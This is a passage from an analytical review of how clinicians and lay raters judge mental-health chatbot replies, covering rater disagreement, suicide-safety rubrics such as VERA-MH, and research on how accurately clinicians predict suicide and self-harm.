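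Once the user became suicidal, the therapists wanted the chatbots to be more directive. The therapists would have asked the usual direct questions about risk and firmly guided the user to emergency help. The chatbots had given plenty of instructions about family problems but became tentative about suicide. Pi wrote "please don't do that", and Replika said there were many reasons to stick around. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific emergency number, and two of those gave it late.

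This change in the user's needs may also have affected which chatbot the therapists preferred. ChatGPT ranked last for the family conversation, where the differences between chatbots were not significant, but first for the suicidal one, where the differences were significant. A single overall score for ChatGPT would hide this change in rank.

Scholich and colleagues' method was bound to produce more objections than a rating scale would. The therapists knew they were reading chatbots, had just written their own replies, and had only chatbot conversations to criticise. They also disagreed with one another. When Replika said the user seemed to have symptoms of social anxiety, half liked the wording and half thought it sounded like a diagnosis. Because no lay people did the same exercise, the study can't show which of these objections only a clinician would make.

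### Why scores can agree when objections don't

Clinicians and lay people can both tell when a reply is clear, warm and detailed, and replies with these qualities score higher on most rating scales. Clinicians may also notice other problems, such as a missing question about suicide, but some scales, like the ones Bai and colleagues used, have no item for them. Clinicians can reflect these problems in an overall score, but a strong chatbot answer with one bad sentence may still deserve a higher score than a careless human answer.

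A therapist can consistently rate ChatGPT's answer above a forum answer and still think ChatGPT is unsuitable for patients. So when a developer reports that clinicians preferred its chatbot, it matters what the clinicians compared it with and whether they could explain their objections. Even if clinicians and the public both prefer a chatbot's replies, that doesn't show that the replies help people.

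### Long replies and weak competitors

Answer length probably explains some of the agreement. In Wang, Keedy and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's and Llama's answers were longer than therapists' answers about 98% of the time, and Gemini's were longer about 83% of the time. The therapists' answers scored as easier to read on a standard formula, but both groups found the models' answers clearer. In one study Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full answers seemed significantly more empathic than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief answers did not.

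Length can't explain everything, though. Li and colleagues limited the models' answers to 250 words, and the models still won. The Swedish experts' answers had a median length of 834 words and did no better than GPT-4's. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study preferred Pi's shorter, more conversational style to ChatGPT's long replies, which suggests that professionals don't always reward length.

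The human answers that chatbots were compared with were often weak. Therapists on Counsel Chat were answering strangers in public, and the physicians on Reddit were volunteers who may have been in a hurry. Li and colleagues tried to choose good human answers by taking the most upvoted one for each question, but professionals rated these only 2.60 on average for overall quality.

Only two of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review had professionals who were answering their own patients and could see their records. ChatGPT scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the professionals in one, about half its average advantage in the pooled results, and the professionals scored 0.99 higher in the other. This suggests that professionals do better when they know the patient, but two studies from different specialties are too few to be sure.

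### Single replies and older models

Judging single replies puts therapists at a further disadvantage, because a good question helps only after the person answers it. Someone reading one reply may prefer five suggestions to a question about what happened. Ruben and colleagues left out answers that asked for more information, since these implied that the conversation would continue. Scholich and colleagues used longer conversations, but their users' messages followed a script, so a useful question couldn't lead to a more revealing answer.

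Most of these studies tested outdated models, such as GPT-4. Newer models may outscore humans by more. In *Mind Companion* (2026), 11 mental-health professionals compared replies from GPT-5.2 and a human therapist without knowing which were which. On average, they rated GPT-5.2 5.30 for overall therapeutic quality and the therapist 3.52. The comparison may have been unfair to the therapist, because the professionals also judged how well the replies followed a particular treatment, acceptance and commitment therapy, and thought only 38% of the therapist's did.

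Better scores don't necessarily mean fewer professional objections. In a second part of CounselBench, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, and five others checked the answers of nine models. GPT-5 seemed apathetic in 15% of the relevant answers, compared with 70% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But it suggested specific therapy techniques in 85%, up from 20%, and recommended medication in 47%, up from 5%. Each fault had only about 20 questions, and because the questions were meant to be difficult, these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

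## Do clinicians agree with one another?

Clinicians agree fairly well on narrow questions about what a chatbot did or failed to do, but much less on how safe, empathic or appropriate a reply is overall. This disagreement affects every comparison that treats clinicians as the standard, because a lay rater can't match all of them when they differ.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages to cover problems such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user with a drinking problem admits to drinking far more than before, while another mentions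 only that their after-work routine has become more elaborate.

The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales. Two covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The other six covered correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply explains the chatbot's limits and when to see a professional. Before they started, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. They did not know which model had written each reply.

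The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 on boundaries to 0.295 on active listening. Under the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues used, anything below 0.40 is poor. Some of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of their comparisons and a lower score in only 15%.

In the paper's table, replies about hallucinations produced marginally more disagreement than those about suicide and self-harm, which the abstract ranks highest. The table gives the average distance of the three scores from their mean. This was 0.60 for both hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest figure. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67. The average difference between topics is therefore modest, but seven of the ten replies with the most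 disagreement were about suicide or self-harm, which made up only a fifth of the sample.

The replies about suicide may simply have varied more in quality. Raters have little room to disagree when nearly every reply on a topic is fine. An ICC for each topic would help settle this, but the paper gives ICCs only for the eight scales.

### Three outlooks

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the ratings and found that the psychiatrists had looked for different things. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed harmless replies, even if they missed a chance to help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context, because a reply that works in one community may be wrong in another.

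The table shows their average scores. A higher score is better on every scale, including the two for harm.

| Scale | A (safety first) | B (engagement) | C (cultural context) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
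| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

The largest gap was on boundaries, where C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2. C explained that a reply earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did. C thought the reminder essential because a chatbot can't determine how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

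The paper also reports that when A gave a reply a 4 on boundaries, C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. C gave nearly every reply a 2, so the figure would be about as high if C's scores were unrelated to A's, and it does not show that the two directly opposed each other.

The interviews explain the argument over boundaries convincingly, but the harm scores fit the three outlooks much less well. The rubric gives a 5 to a reply with no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores mean that C saw the least danger of the three. B saw the most, although A claimed to put safety first. Jafari and colleagues misread C's scores as showing that C found the replies the most dangerous, which would match C's strictness elsewhere. With one psychiatrist per outlook, it is also hard to separate a clinical philosophy from a personal habit of marking high or low.

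### Would more calibration have helped?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would have helped. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and more discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgement. The researchers also thought the psychiatrists understood the scales but disagreed about what a chatbot should do, so agreement would have required someone to give up a defensible professional position. Finally, as psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," so there may have been no correct answer for discussion to uncover.

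These reasons are strongest for boundaries, but even there the rubric is partly responsible for the disagreement. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as clearly stating the chatbot's role and recommending professional care when needed. Because each description combines two things, a reply that doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI but sensibly recommends a therapist fits half of each, and A and C could both defend their scores from the text. If the rubric had asked about disclosure and recommending professional care separately, the two psychiatrists would probably have given the same answers. They would still have disagreed about whether a reply without the disclosure was acceptable, but a developer could have seen exactly where they disagreed.

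The study also can't show how much of the disagreement was principled and how much was ordinary error. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have rated the same reply differently a month later. Clearer scales or more practice might reduce that inconsistency.

Rating single replies also made the task harder, because the three psychiatrists had to imagine a patient they would normally know something about. B pointed out that two raters may picture different people and so disagree about the same text. A longer conversation would supply some of the missing details, but Jafari and colleagues warn that it could also give raters new things to disagree about.

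Many scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, which can lower the ICC even if raters are just as consistent. Suppose real differences between replies contribute a variance of 1 to the scores and disagreement between raters contributes another 1. The ICC is 1 / 2, or 0.5. If the researchers then replace the weak replies with good ones, so that real differences contribute only 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. This effect probably lowered the ICCs for harm, on which the three psychiatrists averaged between 3.9 and 4.8, but it can't explain a gap of 1.7 points on boundaries.

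The study also used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. The paper's 95% interval for the overall ICC is narrow, from 0.245 to 0.293, presumably because there were so many replies, but another three psychiatrists might have agreed much better or worse. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that serious disagreement can happen and ask for it to be repeated with other panels.

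Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* describes an informal follow-up in which the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a meeting of the American Psychiatric Association. The psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, which makes it less likely that the original three were unusual. But the article doesn't describe the replies the audience judged, and the researchers had good reason to show a contested example because they were presenting a study on disagreement.

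### What happens when more clinicians are added

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to average more of them. Let r be the ICC for one rater, so that a share r of the variation in scores comes from real differences between replies and the remaining 1 − r comes from the raters. Averaging k raters keeps the real differences but divides the rest by k, provided the raters' errors are independent. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to:

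kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With the overall ICC of 0.269, the reliability of three psychiatrists' averaged ratings is 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525, which matches the figure in the paper. The last column of the table shows how many similar psychiatrists are needed to reach 0.75, which is excellent under the guidelines.

| Scale | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Number needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
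| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Overall | 0.269 | 0.525 | 9 |

The overall figure slightly overstates agreement. It is higher than the average of the eight separate ICCs (0.21), probably because pooling the scales also counts the differences between them. For example, all three psychiatrists scored relevance above boundaries, which raises the pooled ICC but doesn't help distinguish good replies from bad ones. With an ICC of 0.21, a developer would need 12 psychiatrists instead of nine.

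Few studies could afford 32 psychiatrists to score boundaries, and their average might still not be what the developer wants. If half of all psychiatrists shared A's standard and half shared C's, a reply with a recommendation to see a therapist but no mention that an AI wrote it would get a 4 from one half and a 2 from the other. A panel of three could average anything from 2 to 4, depending on who was on it, while a panel of 100 would almost always average close to 3. The larger panel is much more reliable, in that another panel of 100 would get nearly the same number. But on this rubric, a 3 describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive, and nobody on the panel would think this reply fits that description.

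Kiana Jafari told Stanford that averaging such scores steers a model toward "no one's ideal at all". That is a fair description of the boundaries scale, but an average can still put replies in a sensible order when clinicians differ mainly in strictness or make unrelated mistakes. Averaging becomes a problem when they hold different standards. A developer might try to satisfy both A and C by adding a clear disclaimer to every reply, but Jafari and colleagues note that strict boundaries can alienate people who depend on easily available support. Somebody has to decide whether the disclaimer is worth that risk, and developers who average the scores make that decision without anyone having argued for it.

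### A narrower test of suicide safety

Clinicians eventually reached much better agreement when using VERA-MH, the suicide-safety test developed by the mental-health company Spring Health, but their agreement was poor at first. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 licensed clinicians rated 75 simulated conversations. Two clinicians who rated the same conversation gave different answers 57% of the time. They agreed least on whether the chatbot had taken appropriate action. Belli and colleagues blamed the disagreement on limited training and a rubric that did not clearly separate its response options.

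The company then rewrote the rubric and trained its raters more thoroughly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six experienced clinicians rated 90 new simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They judged whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of AI. They rated each of these as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

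Krippendorff's alpha among the clinicians was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). The study reports that they disagreed 25% of the time, but this counts every judgement on which the three were not unanimous. When counted by pairs, as in the early trial, disagreement fell from 57% in that trial to 17% (229 of 1,350 comparisons). The rubric, the training, the clinicians and the conversations had all changed, so no one can tell how much each contributed.

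The rewritten rubric in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is a sequence of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious faults. Belli, Bentley and colleagues credit this structure with making clinicians more consistent. Many of the questions are about visible omissions, such as failing to check that the user was safe or to give a 24-hour crisis line. Of the clinicians' 322 ratings of high potential for harm, 279 were for problems with asking about risk or guiding the user to help, and only two were for the chatbot's supportive style.

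Clinicians agreed less where the rubric left more to judgement. When they rated how well the chatbot guided users to human care, which includes whether it addressed users' reasons for not seeking help, at least one clinician dissented on 34% of conversations. Across all ratings, when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm, the two ends of the scale. These 63 disagreements were probably less serious than they look, because a single "yes" can move a rating from one end to the other. Two clinicians may have differed only over whether one question counted as asking about suicide.

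GPT-4o, judging with the same rubric, agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at 0.81. This is slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, but it doesn't mean GPT-4o is the better rater, because a majority verdict is steadier than any one clinician's rating. Three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

The better figures come from a study with a clear conflict of interest. All the researchers worked for Spring Health's parent company and owned equity in it. Spring Health paid for the study and employed the six clinicians, who rated the conversations as part of their jobs. The company stands to gain if others adopt its test, and poor agreement would have damaged the test's credibility. It has published the conversations and ratings, so anyone can check the calculation, but outsiders can't tell from the data whether clinicians elsewhere would have agreed as closely.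 *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* acknowledges that shared training, culture and risk policies may have raised the figure. The clinicians also received general feedback after every 30 conversations, although their agreement did not rise during the study.

The VERA-MH rubric also settles some disputes in advance. It rates a chatbot that doesn't mention it is an AI as suboptimal, with low potential for harm. Psychiatrists A and C disagreed on this point. If both followed the rule, their agreement would show that the rule is clear, but not that either of them accepts it.

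### OpenAI's 71–77%

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was desirable, which the company calls "fair" reliability. The topics included suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The 71% is raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. Kappa corrects for chance, so it depends on how many replies the clinicians marked undesirable. It would be 0.42 if they each marked half and 0.09 if they each marked a fifth. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. When two experts were each compared with an AI judge on whether counselling dialogues were harmful, raw agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was 0.33 to 0.39.

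The VERA-MH clinicians agreed in 83% of their paired comparisons, even though they had four options and OpenAI's clinicians seem to have had two. OpenAI deliberately chose challenging conversations, so its set may have been harder. Its network also spans 60 countries and several professions, and each clinician had to decide how much weight to give to safety, warmth and usefulness when judging what was "desirable".

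OpenAI found that the new GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. This level of disagreement doesn't overturn that finding, because a strict clinician and a lenient one can both see that one model does better than another. The number of undesired replies that remain is much less certain, because it depends on which clinician's threshold OpenAI uses.

### What raises agreement

Studies are hard to compare with one another because they differ in so many ways. A few give a cleaner test by asking the same people several questions about the same material. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), pairs of coders read 200 replies that discussed mental-health treatments. Their alpha was 0.84 on whether the reply advised against a treatment, but 0.61 when they had to choose between four stances. In an earlier round, most of their disagreements were over whether a reply recommended a treatment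 or was neutral about it. The simpler question puts both answers in the same category, so those disagreements no longer count. The coders did agree more on the simpler question, but their answers recorded less about each reply.

Judging how serious a problem is seems especially hard. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians classified users' messages and later resolved their differences. Among 52 messages they had classified differently, they disagreed about severity in 34 but about the type of problem in only 13, even though there were more types than severity levels. These figures cover only contested messages, so the clinicians would have agreed more often across the whole set.

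Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, found a similar pattern among six clinicians, some of them trainees, who rated 151 simulated conversations. The clinicians chose the same level of suicide risk 65.7% of the time. They agreed 83.3% of the time on how well the chatbot had explored that risk, and 98.2% of the time on its clinical judgement across all the risks in the study. The last figure is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the chatbots scored close to 100 for clinical judgement, and raters who give almost everything full marks will almost always agree. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes an AI judge of psychological safety, warns about this effect. Bunched scores can raise raw agreement while lowering an ICC.

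Raters also agree more when they are judging visible behaviour. A medical study outside mental health, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), found that narrow items tied to specific behaviours gave more reproducible results than several of its broad ratings. The two trained annotators in *What Users Cannot See* reached a kappa of 0.80 on soothing and 0.69 on reframing, but 0.40 on endorsement, which requires judging what the chatbot had grounds to say.

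Specific criteria don't guarantee agreement, because clinicians also have to decide when each one applies. *SAFE-Teen* has 22 criteria, and its AI judge scores each conversation only on those that apply. Two clinicians may agree that a chatbot should ask about access to pills but disagree about whether a particular teenager has said anything that calls for the question.

The same difficulty may explain an odd result in *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (Park, Abbasian and colleagues, 2024). Three experts scored GPT-3.5's answers to 100 questions. Their average scores were 7.2, 5.0 and 1.6 out of 10 for whether the chatbot consistently recommended immediate professional help for life-threatening symptoms, but 8.0, 7.5 and 7.9 for whether it helped people manage their own health. Many of the questions were about matters such as insomnia or anger, where there was no emergency. If the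 form had no "not relevant" option, one expert may have given those answers a 1 for recommending immediate help and another a 10.

A shared purpose probably helps clinicians decide which considerations apply. The VERA-MH clinicians knew they were checking only for suicide safety, while Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had to judge replies for any user in any situation. In effect, psychiatrist A was checking for harm and psychiatrist B for whether the person would come back. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis service could give more weight to clinicians whose outlook suits its work, but this is harder for a general chatbot, because its next user may be in crisis or just curious about coping strategies. The idea that a shared purpose helps is plausible but untested. An experiment would need to give two groups of clinicians the same replies and tell only one group what the chatbot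 was for.

Agreement among clinicians also establishes less when their rating tool has a narrow purpose. If six clinicians used VERA-MH to rate the reply that told a man with panic attacks to avoid the bus, they would all mark it "not relevant" on every dimension, because he showed no sign of suicide risk. Their ratings would agree perfectly but would not record that the advice was bad.

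## Does clinical training make judgements of safety and benefit more accurate?

Clinicians can judge a reply differently from lay raters without judging it more accurately. To show that they are more accurate, a researcher needs to check the ratings against independent evidence, such as a later suicide attempt or a fall in symptoms. *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Tracey, Wampold and colleagues, 2015) discusses two standards of expertise proposed by Shanteau and Weiss. Coherence is agreement with a profession's theories and usual practice, which an astrologer can achieve without making accurate predictions. Correspondence is agreement with external reality.

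Studies that compare lay raters' and clinicians' judgements of chatbot replies test the coherence of those judgements rather than their accuracy. Decades of research have examined whether therapists and psychiatrists judge accurately, and most of the results are discouraging.

### Small gains from experience

*Clinical Judgment, Clinical Training, and Professional Experience* (1989), one of several reviews of this research by the psychologist Howard Garb, found little evidence that years of experience made clinicians' judgements more accurate. It found somewhat more evidence that training did. Clinicians tended to do better than lay judges when they worked from interviews or a structured personality questionnaire, but not when they interpreted inkblots and similar tests.

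*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians, whose tasks included diagnosis, prognosis and choosing a treatment. Clinicians with more education or experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen clinician with more education or experience would be more accurate than one with less about 53% of the time. The paper describes the effect as an increase of almost 13% in accuracy, which is probably a relative increase, such as from 47% to 53% of judgements being correct. An extension to studies from 1997 to 2010 found a similar effect of 0.16.

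Spengler and colleagues found about the same effect of experience across the kinds of study they compared, so their result doesn't identify a task on which experience helps more. It is also limited evidence about lay raters, because many of the studies compared people who all had some training. One study in the meta-analysis compared people with no clinical experience to people with a lot, and its effect of 1.71 was among the largest. Early training may therefore matter much more than later years of practice, but a single study can't establish that.

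Clinicians' knowledge can also mislead them. *Are Clinicians Better Than Lay Judges at Recalling Case Details?* found that clinicians remembered more of the written cases than lay judges did, but also had more false memories when a case was complex and its details didn't fit together. The paper attributes these false memories to clinicians' existing ideas about what such cases look like. A clinician who reads a long chatbot conversation could similarly recall a warning sign that the user never mentioned.

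A clinician's confidence is also a weak guide to accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* found only a small link between the two across 36 studies and 1,485 clinicians.

### Why therapists learn slowly from practice

Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Psychotherapy*, concluded that it was reasonable to call psychotherapy a profession without expertise. The conclusion upset some therapists, and a follow-up article explained that it was about the profession as a whole. Some individual therapists may be experts, but therapists in general do not seem to get better with practice.

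Tracey and colleagues' main explanation is a lack of usable feedback. A therapist rarely finds out how a client is doing six months or a year after treatment ends. If a client stops coming, the therapist may not know whether they recovered or gave up. Few therapists can compare their results with their colleagues'. The researchers cite a study of 173 therapists and more than 6,000 clients in which therapists' results became slightly worse over an average of five years. Experienced therapists often take on more difficult clients, which makes such findings hard to interpret.

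Clients tend to do better when their therapists get regular information about their progress. But no one had shown that this feedback made therapists better over time, so Tracey and colleagues argue that therapists also need deliberate practice, such as looking for evidence against their first impression of a client.

Someone who rates chatbot replies gets even less feedback than a therapist, who at least sees the client again the next week. The rater scores a reply to a stranger and moves on without finding out whether it helped. A clinician could rate thousands of replies this way and become faster and more consistent without getting better at judging which ones help.

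### Forecasting suicide and self-harm

Suicide prediction is an unusually clear test of accuracy because researchers can check who later died. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies of 315,309 people, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. Over about five years, 5.5% of the patients classed as high risk died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The high-risk group's odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high, but about 95% of its members did not die by suicide, and it included only 56% of the people who did. Predictions were no more accurate in the newer studies than in the older ones.

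Those studies tested rating scales and statistical models, so they do not measure clinicians' own judgement. Woodford, Spittal and colleagues examined unaided predictions in *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, which covers eight evaluations and 22,499 predictions. The outcome was self-harm or a suicide attempt, usually within a year of a hospital visit. Clinicians identified only 31% of the patients who went on to harm themselves (sensitivity) and 85% of those who did not (specificity). Their predictions were still somewhat informative, since 22% of the patients they called high risk harmed themselves again, against 11% of those they called low risk.

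Sensitivity depends heavily on how readily clinicians call someone high risk. One evaluation counted medium risk as high, which put 66% of cases in the high-risk group and raised sensitivity to 85%. In the other seven evaluations, sensitivity ranged from 12% to 45%.

One British study in the review had results for both emergency department staff and mental-health specialists.

| | Emergency staff | Mental-health specialists |
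|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 32% | 17% |
| Specificity | 82% | 90% |
| High-risk patients who harmed themselves again | 21% | 20% |

The specialists labelled patients high-risk less often, but their high-risk labels were no more informative. The two groups did not assess exactly the same patients, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that psychiatric training improved the forecast.

Patients rated high-risk may have received better care, which would make a correct prediction look wrong. Woodford and colleagues found that this could explain only a small part of the errors, because many patients don't attend follow-up care and even the most effective therapy lowers repeated self-harm by only about ten percentage points.

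Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, tested how well clinicians' assessments and other information predicted suicide attempts among 1,818 patients at a Boston emergency department. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who later attempted suicide had received a higher risk score than one who did not; guessing gives 0.5. The clinicians' assessments reached 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six. A statistical model based on patients' own answers to a questionnaire reached 0.76 and 0.77 for the same periods, and adding the clinicians' assessments barely improved it.

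The comparison was a little unfair to the clinicians, who had to estimate how likely an attempt was if the patient went untreated, although patients may well have received treatment. A machine-learning model also weighed the patients' answers to dozens of questions. But patients do seem to know a good deal about their own risk. In *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items*, items from standard risk scales did not outperform either the clinician's or the patient's overall estimate of whether the patient would self-harm again.

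There is less evidence on how well clinicians predict death by suicide. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* describes a study by Randall and colleagues in which clinicians had an AUC of 0.73 for attempts but only 0.55 for deaths. The 95% interval for deaths ran from 0.36 to 0.73, so their predictions of death may have been anywhere from useless to fairly good.

### Why rare events defeat good forecasters

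Suicide is hard to predict largely because it is rare. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) considered a method with Large and colleagues' sensitivity and specificity, applied by clinicians to people who had just left a psychiatric hospital. They estimated that it would raise about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction of a suicide within a year, and about 660 for every correct prediction within a week, because far fewer people die by suicide in a week. Yet a clinician deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk over the next few days.

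Clinicians with similar skill make positive predictions that are more often correct when the outcome is common. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians predicted which patients would injure themselves after treatment. Their AUC was 0.65, close to that of the Boston clinicians, but 61% of their positive predictions were correct, because about half of the patients with known outcomes injured themselves.

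Algorithms have the same difficulty predicting suicide and self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reviewed 53 studies and found that only 6% to 17% of the algorithms' positive predictions were correct, despite a specificity above 90%.

Teismann and colleagues give other reasons why suicide is hard to predict, which more training would not remove. About half or more of people with suicidal thoughts don't tell anyone, the thoughts can change within hours, and some people attempt suicide without planning it.

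### Why clinicians can still judge a reply

A clinician's opinion of a chatbot's reply can still be useful, because judging the reply doesn't require predicting what the user will do. If a user writes that they have collected pills and the chatbot answers with a breathing exercise, the reply is bad whether or not the user would have taken the pills. The rater needs to know what the user disclosed and how a competent helper would respond.

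Teismann and colleagues make a similar argument about treatment. Doctors take chest pain seriously without knowing which patients will die, and they adjust care to how severe the symptoms are. The paper recommends treating suicidal thoughts the same way, by asking what led to the crisis, what keeps it going and what the person needs to feel safer. It also reports that brief safety planning, in which a person prepares for the next crisis, reduces repeated attempts. Clinicians can offer this planning without first predicting who will attempt suicide again.

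According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, the 2022 British guideline on self-harm says that services should focus on the person's needs and safety, and should not use risk scales to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment.

The prediction research does cast doubt on scales that ask raters for a forecast. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists scored how likely each reply was to cause harm, and this was one of the scales on which they agreed least. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that they were right, because nobody knew how often such replies lead to harm. A rubric that lets a chatbot skip questions about suicide when a user seems to be at low risk has the same weakness, because it relies on a classification that clinicians get wrong even after meeting the patient.

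### Observers' scores and clients' recovery

Psychotherapy researchers also face the question of whether anyone can judge therapeutic impact from a transcript. Experts often listen to recorded sessions and score the therapist's competence with a detailed rubric, and researchers can then check whether clients of highly rated therapists recover better.

Ratings of therapists' competence generally predict treatment outcomes only slightly, if at all. *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined 36 studies and found a correlation of 0.07 between rated competence and outcome, and of 0.02 between how closely therapists followed the treatment manual and outcome. Tracey and colleagues note that the evidence linking competence to outcome was somewhat stronger in the treatment of depression.

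Ratings of the relationship between client and therapist predict outcome better than ratings of competence do. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies and found a correlation of about 0.28 between relationship ratings and outcome. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in outcome associated with the rating, which is about 8% for the relationship and 0.5% for competence.

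The two figures differ in what people rated as well as in who rated it, so they don't show that clients are better judges than experts. Flückiger and colleagues' total includes ratings by therapists and outside observers as well as clients, and observers' ratings of the relationship also predicted outcome. An outsider can therefore learn something about how treatment will go by listening to a session, but competence, as the rubrics define it, may be the wrong thing to rate.

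Both correlations have other explanations too. Many of the therapists in competence studies had been selected and trained for a trial, and if they were all fairly good, their scores varied too little to predict much. The correlation for relationship ratings may be inflated, because clients who are already improving tend to think well of their therapist, and because clients often rate both the relationship and their own symptoms.

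Even 8% leaves most of the variation unexplained. Tracey and colleagues attribute much of it to the clients, including how severe their problems are, how motivated they are and how much support they have. A chatbot transcript contains little of this information.

Crowdworkers' ratings of empathy came closer than experts' ratings to what support-seekers said they felt, but this doesn't show that lay raters can judge therapeutic impact. Feeling understood right after one reply may not last or lead to any benefit. The clients in Flückiger and colleagues' studies, by contrast, were rating someone they had worked with, often over several sessions.

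### Training that seems to have helped callers

A trial on American crisis lines came closer to linking helpers' training with benefit to callers. Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned the order in which 17 crisis centres received Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a workshop on how to talk with someone who is suicidal. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls without knowing which training the counsellor had received.

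According to SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), callers were more likely to end the call feeling more hopeful and less depressed, overwhelmed or suicidal if their counsellor had taken ASIST. The trained counsellors kept callers on the line longer and talked more with them about their reasons for living, their mixed feelings about dying, and friends or family who could help. But they did not show more empathy, build better rapport or ask more about suicide plans and past attempts.

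Raters usually score chatbots on empathy and on whether they ask about risk. A panel that scored these calls only on these qualities would have found no difference between the two groups of counsellors and missed the callers' improvement. The result doesn't show that empathy is useless, because both groups may have shown plenty of it. All the counsellors had received their centre's ordinary training, so the trial compared one kind of training with another.

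LivingWorks (2023), the company that sells ASIST, reports that risk assessment had no significant relationship with callers' outcomes in the trial. This result is harder to reconcile with expert standards for replies to suicidal people. But counsellors ask about a plan mainly to find out whether the caller needs emergency help, which they can learn without improving the caller's mood.

The monitors presumably judged callers' moods from what they heard, so the outcome was itself an observer's reading of a conversation. The trial also measured this outcome only until the end of the call, and LivingWorks does not claim that it showed fewer suicides. The company goes too far in treating the extra time spent discussing reasons for living as the proven cause of the benefit. The trial assigned training at random, but not what counsellors then said, so hopeful callers may simply have been more willing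 to talk about reasons for living.

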